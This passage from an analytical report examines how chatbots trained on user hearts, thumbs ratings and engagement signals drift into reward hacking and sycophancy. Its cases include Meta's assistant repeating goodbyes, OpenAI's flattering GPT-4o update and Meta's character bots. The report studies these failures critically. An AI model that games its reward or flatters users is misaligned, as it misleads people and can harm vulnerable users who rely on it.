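Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and report that they saw it only with the heavier weight, because the version trained with the lighter weight did not repeat its goodbyes. But in that version, the rate of "bye" had nearly tripled and the follow-up questions had halved. This seems to be a milder form of the same behavior, and a company that looked only for absurd transcripts would have missed it.

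The extra goodbyes can account for only a small part of the extra hearts. With the heavier weight, about 2% of all messages gained a "bye". If that made each of them twice as likely to get a heart, it would explain about 20 of the 280 extra hearts per million messages. The rest must come from other changes, such as the warmer tone or replies that close a conversation without using the word. So even if Meta had blocked the word "bye", most of the effect of training would have remained.

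The drop in follow-up questions could matter more to a lonely user. In one of Meta's examples, a user says their day is going badly. The original model offers sympathy and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply that the heart model scored higher offers much the same sympathy, adds that tough times are temporary, and ends by pointing to support resources. Han and colleagues attribute the higher score to the resources and the missing question. A question invites another message, while a kind closing remark gives the user nothing to do but react to it. But someone who wants to talk about their bad day might prefer the question.

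Chai's continuation label would have had the opposite effect, since it penalised goodbyes and rewarded anything that drew another reply. Both companies were trying to learn what users like, but hearts favoured ending the conversation, so a companion trained on them might let people go too readily. One trained on Chai's label might always try to keep them talking.

To fix this, Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is already high. In their experiment, each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward was not applied directly to the replies scored for hearts. The fix requires a second reward model that can detect an unhelpful goodbye. Meta had one trained on expert judgments, but a small deployer would have to buy or borrow one, and a model trained to rate a general assistant's replies may rate love stories inaccurately.

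### Refusals and facts

The heart reward model also gave low scores to proper refusals. People seldom send a heart to an assistant that has just refused a request, even when the refusal was right. Because Meta counted every message without a heart as a 0, the log contained many refusals marked bad and hardly any marked good.

Han and colleagues used a simple safety classifier to remove the worst of these examples from the training data, but this made little difference. They then left the data unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to limit unsafe answers. This largely worked, since unsafe answers rose only slightly. A company that trained on hearts alone would have nothing to offset the pressure against refusing.

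The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. When the team read through the hearted messages, it found that the factual answers among them were ones users perceived as correct. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so when they react, they can't tell a confident mistake from the truth. If both get hearts at about the same rate, a model can't learn from the labels to prefer the truth. Han and colleagues concluded that the heart reward was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

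The study did not measure sycophancy, so it can't show whether the cheerful models also agreed with people more. One high-scoring reply was a pep talk in street slang, urging someone to leave "thug life" behind. It is affectionate and encouraging, but it doesn't endorse what the person is doing. Hearts may reward warmth more than agreement, though in many conversations agreeing is the easiest way to be warm.

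### Larger gains in companionship

Meta sorted the conversations by purpose and compared the change in hearts across the ten most common uses. Hearts increased most in roleplay and character chat, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. These are also the uses where people had left the most hearts in the training data.

That overlap is probably part of the explanation, since the reward model had more examples of success to learn from there. The training also matters because it mainly changed the assistant's tone, which is a large part of what a reply can offer in a conversation about a break-up but adds little when someone wants a working spreadsheet formula.

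A companion app is built entirely around these uses. Its users would probably give hearts more often than Meta AI's do, so the company would need fewer messages to train a reward model and could expect a larger gain. It would also get few requests for things like facts or calculations, where a drop in quality would be easy to notice. Meta later built character chatbots and trained them on both raters' judgments and user signals.

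### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's is the best-documented case of a company releasing a model update partly trained on thumbs ratings and then withdrawing it, though it was not a controlled experiment. The update was to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The update it later withdrew came next, reaching all users on 25 April 2025.

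OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI believes that this and the other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It has not published its reward weights, but Meta's figures show how adding a reward can weaken existing ones. When Meta added a heart reward with a weight of 0.3, the combined share of helpfulness and safety in the total weight fell from 100% to 77%, although Meta had not lowered their weights.

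It is less clear how new the use of thumbs was. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, describes thumbs ratings as one of the usual ways the company teaches its models to behave, and says the mistake was focusing too much on short-term feedback. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, suggested at the time that the cause was probably the one Schulman had worried about, users judging the answers to their own prompts. That may well be true, but ChatGPT's thumbs ratings have always come from users judging the answers to their own prompts, so the April update probably differed in how much the ratings counted.

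### What the tests showed before release

OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which ran the model on a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. But none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. The safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so a model that told ordinary people their ideas were brilliant could still pass.

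The A/B tests looked good as well. In these tests, OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the winning version was called HH internally. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

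These tests could hardly have exposed the problem. A model trained on thumbs ratings should do well on a test that counts them, just as training on Chai's continuation labels led to longer conversations. People really did like the model's answers, so a larger or longer test of the same kind might only have made OpenAI more confident.

The model's testers were less happy with it. OpenAI reports that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a clearer warning. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and excessive in its praise, and three employees recalled that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The two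 accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but in both, the testers had doubts, the numbers showed no problem, and OpenAI went with the numbers. The company has since called this the wrong decision.

### Why OpenAI withdrew it

Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was praising them too much. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention someone who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. OpenAI reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It lists mental health and emotional over-reliance among the risks.

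By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the model was not good enough. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

People complained loudly about a model that had won its A/B tests. OpenAI's explanation is that short-term feedback does not capture how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment that is pleasant at first can be tiresome by the tenth time. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, who may not be typical. Perhaps most people still liked the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the model because it judged that they shouldn't be getting it, a decision thumbs ratings would not have led it to make.

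### How much of it was due to thumbs

OpenAI does not put all the blame on the ratings. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, fresher data, and changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have helped tip the model into sycophancy once they were combined.

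OpenAI does not explain how fresher data could have contributed to the shift. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. It is most specific about the thumbs, saying that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and that this likely amplified the shift. It still defends the ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This fits Chai's finding that avoiding messages with low ratings did more good than pursuing those with the highest.

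Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly that the teams who examined HH traced the problem to OpenAI giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Both accounts point to the ratings, and there is good evidence that thumbs contributed, but how much is unknown. OpenAI has not published the experiment that would settle the matter, a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs reward.

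The problem may have begun earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one of these was the late-March version that OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. OpenAI kept that version to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. So the reward added in April can't explain all of GPT-4o's sycophancy, though earlier training on user signals might explain some of the rest.

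Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often this happens, or whether the people would have fallen ill anyway. HH was available for only a few days, while the conversations ran through the spring and summer, so most of the cases probably involved other versions of the model.

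### What OpenAI has changed since

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality and other behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a new model first.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reports that the company had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It gives no details of the change. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. But OpenAI said it still looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that they find the product useful, and daily return was one of the measures on which HH had won.

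OpenAI made a more concrete change with GPT-5 that same month. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones, then used that score as a reward in training. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

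These large improvements suggest that a company that measures sycophancy directly can train against it. But OpenAI does not explain whether the same grader produced both the training reward and the test results. If it did, part of the improvement could come from the model learning what that grader misses. OpenAI also continued to use user signals to train the router, which chooses the GPT-5 model that answers each message. Those signals include which responses people prefer and when they switch models.

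In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations, and it added tests for emotional reliance.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI set GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. One of them wrote that other models could say "I love you", but that only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

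OpenAI has not given up on training with thumbs. In December 2025, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). The article reports that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on this feedback. The approach was attractive because it had significantly raised ChatGPT's number of daily users when OpenAI used it earlier.

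## Meta's character chatbots, trained on raters and user signals

Meta has also trained chatbots that are much more like companions than its general assistant is. In July 2024, it launched AI Studio in the United States, letting anyone there create a character, choose its personality and tone, and chat with it on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp or the web (Meta, 2024). Early characters included a stress ball named Sammy and a dog that gives positive affirmations. Some users preferred romantic roleplay.

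In March 2026 Meta published a paper on 15 successive versions of the language model behind these characters, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta could learn from both recruited raters and user signals, and it explains why it gave the user signals only a minor role. Meta halted teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*). In August it stopped letting people create or edit characters, though the existing ones remain active and are moving to newer models.

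### How Meta made each version

Meta began each round with conversations, some from users and some that its staff and outside specialists had held with the characters. It automatically checked these for identifying details before raters saw them. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta, possibly on other projects, told Business Insider that they saw more unredacted personal data on Meta's projects than in similar work elsewhere (Smith, 2025).

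Raters compared two replies written for the same point in a conversation and picked the more engaging one. They also marked replies that broke the character's instructions, and edited some of them. Meta trained reward models on these choices. Some of the models scored one reply at a time, and others compared two.

Meta then used rejection sampling, keeping the highest-scoring candidate reply to each prompt if its score cleared a threshold. It fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on these replies, along with safety data and other material, and used DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to make the replies more engaging. In this stage, Meta scored only one reply at a time, with the conversation up to that point fixed, so the model got no direct feedback on what its replies might lead to a few days later.

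Before a release, Meta calculated the new version's win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored its reply above the previous version's. A win rate of 50% means no overall improvement by the reward model's scores. Meta then ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and another 10% on the current one. It used conversations from the released version in the next round.

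### Raters often disagreed about what was engaging

Meta had three raters judge each pair of replies taken from user conversations, then tested how well its reward models could predict their choices. Training on these pairs raised one reward model's agreement with a randomly chosen rater only from 59% to about 60%. But on pairs where all three raters agreed, its accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. The training had improved the model's predictions, but single raters' choices were too noisy for the first comparison to show it.

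A reward model can learn what most raters find engaging yet predict one person's choice little better than chance, which is a real limitation for a companion chatbot. Meta found that noisy individual judgments were still good enough for training, because the model could learn people's shared tastes from many of them. Meta warned that this might not hold for tasks that depend on facts.

The ratings also went out of date quickly. Meta's reward model from mid-October 2024 agreed with the next batch of raters' choices in live chats only 51% of the time. After Meta added that batch to the training data, agreement rose to 63%. The raters' tastes had not necessarily changed, since the characters and replies they were comparing had also changed. Either way, if a small deployer bought one batch of ratings and kept using it, its reward model would probably soon stop being much help.

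### Breadth and depth

Meta judged the A/B tests by two measures of engagement, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user chats, counting everyone in the test group, including people who never chat during the week. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among only those who chat at all. If the average user had been chatting on 20% of days, an 8.8% gain in breadth would raise that to about 22%. If active users had been sending 50 messages a week, a 19.4% gain in depth would raise that to about 60.

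| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, internal chats | Win rate, user chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% (± 1.3) | +3.5% (± 4.4) | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 (September) | +1.7% (± 1.0) | +1.4% (± 4.5) | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1% (± 1.2) | +3.8% (± 3.5) | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5% (± 1.0) | +18.2% (± 2.5) | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 (November) | +0.05% (± 0.4) | −2.9% (± 2.7) | 43.7% | 70.7% |
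| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% (± 0.6) | +19.4% (± 2.3) | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8% (± 2.4) | +11.2% (± 3.9) | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4% (± 0.5) | +5.0% (± 1.0) | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions it released after the launch raised engagement. It counts version 8 among the seven, although that version's gain in depth was within the margin of error and its breadth fell slightly. The other six clearly improved at least one measure. If every gain lasted and each version was tested against the one before it, the eight results would compound to gains of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. The new versions therefore did much more to get additional messages from active users than to bring people back on more days.

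Some of this came from pictures rather than better conversation. In version 9, Meta let characters make pictures on request, and it credits that feature with a 1.7% gain in breadth, equal to the version's total gain. In version 10, the characters began sending pictures without being asked, which Meta calls the main reason for that version's gain.

Depth, like Chai's mean conversation length, can fall because a better version has attracted casual users who write little. A one-week test can detect the appeal of something new but is too short to show whether people tire of it or come to depend on it.

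### Four problems with user signals

In a small study, Meta trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, much like Chai's continuation label, and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. Both largely agreed with the reward model trained on raters' choices of the better version, but Meta judged them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. It gives four reasons but no figures for any of them.

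Users may give a thumbs-up to a useful answer but not to the question that made it useful. For example, when a user asks what to cook, a character might ask what is in the fridge before suggesting a recipe, and the user might rate only the recipe. Meta found that its thumbs model came to favor wordy answers over clarifying questions. In a companion app, this could harm users who need a question more than an answer. If a user says she is quitting her job tomorrow, a question about her savings might help her more than a long speech about courage. A continuation label has less of this problem because a question usually gets a reply.

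**Users often give a thumbs-up as a conversation is closing**, when the character is thanking them or wishing them a good night. Training then rewards the pleasantries, as it did when Meta's assistant, trained on heart reactions, learned to keep saying "bye". Meta calls these closing remarks flattery and says they reproduce ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4o's worst fault was endorsing people's doubts and impulsive plans, which a character doesn't do by wishing someone good night.

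Meta found that the ratio of positive to negative labels differed considerably between kinds of chat, such as romantic roleplay and requests for images. Suppose 95% of ratings in romantic chats are positive, but only 70% of those for images. A reward model can then predict ratings fairly well just by recognising the kind of chat, without learning what makes a good love scene. This doesn't help it choose between two replies in the same romantic chat, and it could do harm if a reply can change the kind of chat. A flirtatious reply to a friendly message might score higher simply because it makes the conversation look like a romance.

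Using raters' choices didn't fully prevent a similar problem at Meta. The reward models trained on those choices gave lower scores to longer conversations, whatever the quality of the replies. When Meta looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores, it got four times too many from roleplay and romance. It switched to picking prompts whose replies varied most in score.

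**Ratings reflect the user's mood from earlier messages.** A user who has been laughing for ten minutes may give a thumbs-up to a dull reply, and one who is already annoyed may give a thumbs-down to a good one. Meta's reward models learned to rely on signs of satisfaction earlier in the conversation and gave too little weight to the latest reply.

Late thumbs and thumbs at farewells teach the model particular habits, which a company can look for in the model's replies. Differences in mood and kind of chat are harder to notice, because they make a reward model seem accurate on the log even when it is poor at choosing replies. A company can check for this by testing the reward model on pairs of replies from the same point in a conversation.

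User feedback can still be useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise their answers with and without access to users' feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but language models acting as judges frequently failed to recognise the corrected answer and preferred the worse one. This result supports using what people write more than it supports rewarding a model with thumbs, because a written complaint can identify what went wrong, while a thumbs-down indicates only that something did.

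### Using the signals to rank replies

Meta used its user-signal models' predictions as additional scores when it ranked candidate replies for the fine-tuning data. A reply that users would probably like could move up the ranking, but the final stage of reinforcement learning didn't train the model to raise predicted thumbs or continuation scores.

This is safer because ranking, like Chai's best-of-4, can only choose among replies that existing models have written. Reinforcement learning can move the model towards replies that its predecessor would rarely have produced, and the reward model has had little chance to learn whether people like such replies.

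Some evidence for this distinction comes from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health support chatbot called Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) combined predictions of many user behaviours, such as gaining an insight, agreeing or abandoning the chat, into one score. They used the score both to select replies and for reinforcement learning, and tested the results on simulated users. Under reinforcement learning, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much of substance. The simulated users also showed less insight and more disengagement, although the score was meant to reward insight and penalise disengagement.

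Training a model on pairs of high- and low-scoring replies was much cheaper and did about as well on predicted retention. A policy Slingshot trained this way also increased retention among real users in an A/B test. But this method also had side effects in simulation, where disengagement rose in every version that used the original model as an anchor. A company that uses a score only to rank training examples therefore still needs to check what the model learns from them.

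User signals also continued to influence the model's weights, because Meta fine-tuned the model on the highest-ranked replies. Each round of ranking may have only a small effect, but Meta ran many rounds, and their effects can add up.

### Why version 12 failed

Meta released version 12 in November 2024. One of its reward models, trained on raters' choices in user conversations, scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest win rate of any version. But among real users, breadth of engagement was flat and depth fell by 2.9%. Since breadth didn't rise, an influx of casual users probably doesn't explain the fall in depth.

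Meta concluded that reinforcement learning had overfitted the reward model, meaning that it had produced replies that scored well because of the reward model's mistakes. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had scored version 12's replies above the old version's only 43.7% of the time, a warning sign that the new version was worse.

Meta cites this failure as a reason for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't say whether those signals had any direct part in version 12's reward. The win rate that rose too high came from a model of recruited raters' choices, and training still raised the score without pleasing users. That is a problem with optimising any imperfect reward model, wherever its labels come from.

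Meta also blames excessive emojis, which it says rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 and made replies feel templated. But in Meta's own table, the share of replies with emojis fell from 20.2% in version 10 to 15.9% in version 11, then rose only slightly to 16.7% in version 12. Version 12 may have used more emojis in each reply that had any, which this measure would miss. Meta may also have mixed up two rows, because the 238.5% change it reports for emojis exactly matches the rise in replies containing lists, from 3.9% to 13.2%.

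After version 12, Meta set a safety limit that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and decided to treat a large gap between the internal and user win rates as a warning. Meta reports that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user chats and the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11, one of the most successful releases, would also have exceeded the limit, at 66.5%.

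A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that something has gone wrong. The internal win rate was more informative. It was around 50% or lower for only three versions (8, 12 and 15), the same three that showed no clear gain in breadth. Eight versions are too few to establish a rule, but a small deployer could copy the method cheaply by keeping a second set of judgments out of training and checking whether those judgments also favor a new model.

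The limit also applies only to one release at a time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 60% win rate corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. If eight versions in a row each beat the last by that margin on the same scale, the eighth would beat the original about 96% of the time. Meta retrained its reward models on new judgments along the way, but retraining can't correct for a real preference for flattery among raters and users.

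### Emojis that the reward model could not see

Meta ran another experiment to find out why reinforcement learning increased the number of emojis. It removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not directly raise a reply's score. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

Meta attributes this to language models imitating the style of the conversation so far. If a character has used emojis in its earlier messages, the model tends to use them again, and training can strengthen the pattern. Meta therefore started cleaning up the conversations it used as training prompts, as well as the reward model's input.

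Imitation explains why the emojis were there, but it is less clear why they became more common when the reward model couldn't see them. They may have accompanied something it could see, such as a lively, affectionate tone. If the reward model scored replies with that tone higher, and the chatbot tended to put emojis in them, training would have made both more common. Meta doesn't report a comparison with the same prompts without emojis, which would help to separate the two explanations.

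Under either explanation, flattery would be difficult to remove by hiding it from the reward model. A company could delete compliments from the text before scoring it, but training could still favour them if the remaining text were warmer and more agreeable. Training on past conversations could also pass flattery on to new versions. Meta found that training on prompts from the latest version's conversations, instead of those from earlier versions, increased depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. But those conversations also contain the latest version's habits, which the next version can imitate.

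Meta watched for habits of this kind by comparing how often features such as emojis, lists and stock phrases appeared in preferred and rejected replies, and it tracked them through each stage of training. At one point, "OMG" appeared in about 4% of replies. Cleaning the training data cut repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60%. Agreeing too readily with a user is harder to count than emojis or stock phrases, because it has no fixed wording.

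### More positive, less preachy

Meta used language models as judges to track the characters' tone. It reports that the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share that were preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. It counts both changes as improvements, describing the characters as more uplifting and supportive. The characters probably were more pleasant to talk to, since people who want to chat with a film expert or a pirate don't want a moral lecture. Being cheerful also doesn't require a character to be dishonest, just as it doesn't require a good friend to be.

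But greater sycophancy could produce the same figures. When a user says she plans to quit her job, a character can call her brave or ask how she will pay the rent. A judge rating sentiment would probably score the first reply as more positive, and a judge rating tone might find the second a little preachy. If a new version gave the flattering reply more often, both of Meta's measures would improve.

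A finer measure could tell some of these changes apart. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations and rate the chatbots in them. The researchers found three related parts of sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Readers tended to view excitement favourably and obsequiousness unfavourably, and had mixed views of uncritical agreement. They also tended to see the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic. A sentiment score would probably rise with any of the three, so it can't distinguish an excited character from one that never disagrees.

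Treating all warmth as sycophancy would be just as wrong. *FIGS* (2026) criticises another test, ELEPHANT, for flagging any reply that acknowledges the user's feelings, even if the reply also gives correct and independent advice. Replies written to be cold can pass the test while failing to give people the support they need. By this reasoning, a 15-point rise in positive sentiment might include no additional sycophancy.

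*ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. This gives some reason to expect that training on such preferences would make a model gentler and more validating, but not necessarily more likely to endorse a user's mistaken view.

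In Slingshot's simulations, Zhu and colleagues selected replies only for relational signals, such as appreciation and agreement, and got 97% of the gain in predicted retention that their full combination of signals achieved. The simulated users also showed fewer signs of distress and wrote shorter messages. Zhu and colleagues concluded that these users were disclosing less rather than feeling better, so a company that measured only the mood of the conversation would mistake the change for a success.

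Meta reports no measure of sycophancy, dependence or well-being for any of the 15 versions. It tested the characters' tone on internal conversations, so the figures are weak evidence of how they treated a lonely or distressed user. Meta could learn more by giving all 15 versions the same bad plans and one-sided accounts of quarrels, and counting how often each one took the user's side.

The timing of the changes suggests that user signals were not the main cause. Meta's table shows positive sentiment rising from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, the last version with a figure. More than half of that increase and most of the recorded fall in preachy replies came before the public launch. During that period, Meta trained the characters mainly on the judgments of raters it had recruited and tested them mostly offline, with only small trials on live users.

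Meta asked the raters which reply was more engaging, so their ratings served much the same goal as the user signals. A rater can follow careful guidelines and still reward flattery if the guidelines favor replies that keep a conversation going. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes leaked guidelines for another Meta project, in which contractors helped train AI Studio characters to contact users first. The commercial aim was explicit. According to the guidelines, the work would help to "improve re-engagement and user retention", and the messages had to keep a positive tone. A company that wanted a different kind of companion would have to ask its raters a different question, such as whether a reply was honest or would help the user.

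## What ordinary users and recruited raters each prefer

Meta's character chatbots learned from raters and users at once, so we can't tell whose preferences made their tone increasingly positive. A more direct approach is to skip the trained model and count how often people chose the more agreeable answer in existing comparisons. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta with three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*.

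Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask their own questions, see two answers and vote for the one they prefer. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request themselves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study how people's values differ, in which annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

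The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, about 41,800 in all. For Community Alignment, it compared the chosen answer with each of the three rejected ones.

### Separating agreement from flattery

Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, because agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophantic. Their grader is a language model that works in two steps.

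The grader first labels each of the user's claims. A claim can be valid (the Earth orbits the Sun), partially valid, contested (remote work is more productive), unsupported (turmeric cures arthritis) or invalid (the Great Wall of China is visible from space). Two more labels cover claims that evidence can't settle because they rest on faith or values or describe a personal experience. If a user says her boss yelled at her today, the grader accepts this as plausible unless the claim shows signs of distorted thinking, such as a belief that large groups are conspiring against her.

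The grader then rates the answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge (0) through clarifying questions and neutral replies to explicit validation (6). Leaving out a relevant concern counts as mild agreement. Combining the two steps shows whether the agreement was appropriate. Suppose the user who plans to resign says she will certainly find a better job within a week. An answer that calls her brave and helps her draft the letter would probably count as inappropriate agreement, while one that sympathises about her boss and then asks how she will pay the rent would not. The method avoids penalising empathy, the fault that *FIGS* found in ELEPHANT.

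Three of the researchers checked the grader by labelling 299 answers, first separately and then after discussing their disagreements. The grader matched their majority verdict 92% of the time. It flagged all 131 answers that they considered inappropriately agreeable, as well as 24 that they did not. On 99 further examples labelled by experts, it matched the experts' labels 93% of the time.

Different graders agreed much less on the preference data itself. When the team repeated the grading with two other language models, any two graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that the two tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. Single labels are therefore unreliable, but averages over thousands of pairs are more reliable. By all three graders' labels, people preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often in every dataset.

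A language model may also classify agreement differently than a user would. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that none of the sycophancy measures they reviewed tested how people perceive the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their grader with the judgments of researchers and experts, but not with those of the people who had asked the questions.

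### A weak overall preference

The margin in this table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

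Ordinary users don't clearly favor agreeable answers more than recruited raters do. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time among ordinary users in Chatbot Arena, about 59% among recruited raters in HH-RLHF, and about 52% among those in Community Alignment. The order of the top two depends on the grader, and one alternative grader gave Chatbot Arena a larger margin than HH-RLHF.

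These figures include agreement with people who were right. The preference for inappropriate agreement is even weaker. When only one answer in a pair agreed inappropriately, Arena voters chose that answer about 55% of the time, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers about 58% and Community Alignment's annotators about 50%.

Arena voters reacted much more strongly to being wrongly contradicted. When only one of the two answers inappropriately challenged the user, voters chose that answer 26% of the time. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a reasonable dislike of bad corrections. A model could still learn from it to avoid all disagreement, because that is easier than working out when disagreement is justified.

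Earlier studies also found small effects. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. It then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held constant. No feature changed it by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also helped an answer.

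The published version of *ELEPHANT* reports that 38% of the preferred answers to 1,445 requests for advice contained emotional validation, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the figures were only 5% and 4%. People's choices lean slightly towards validation in both datasets, which agrees with the Meta result.

### The contrast on moral claims

The averages conceal much larger differences between kinds of claim. The table gives the margin in percentage points for some of them.

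| The user's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +12.1 | +11.1 | −3.2 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

When someone made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, a larger margin than when someone made a valid factual claim. The crowdworkers had little preference, and Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly towards the less agreeable answer.

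In one of the grader's test cases, a man's daughter fell ill after their landlord ignored black mould for six months, and he plans to use several fake accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. One answer sympathises and goes along with the plan. A better one says that his anger makes sense but distinguishes an honest review from a fraudulent campaign.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues report no margins of error and say only that each figure rests on more than 100 comparisons. If there were barely 100 and half were ties, the margin of error would be about 13 points. The Arena result would still be clearly above zero, but the other two could not be distinguished from zero or from each other. This contrast is also the most striking of many the team could have found, so a repeat would probably show a smaller one. The team reran only the overall comparison with other graders, not this breakdown.

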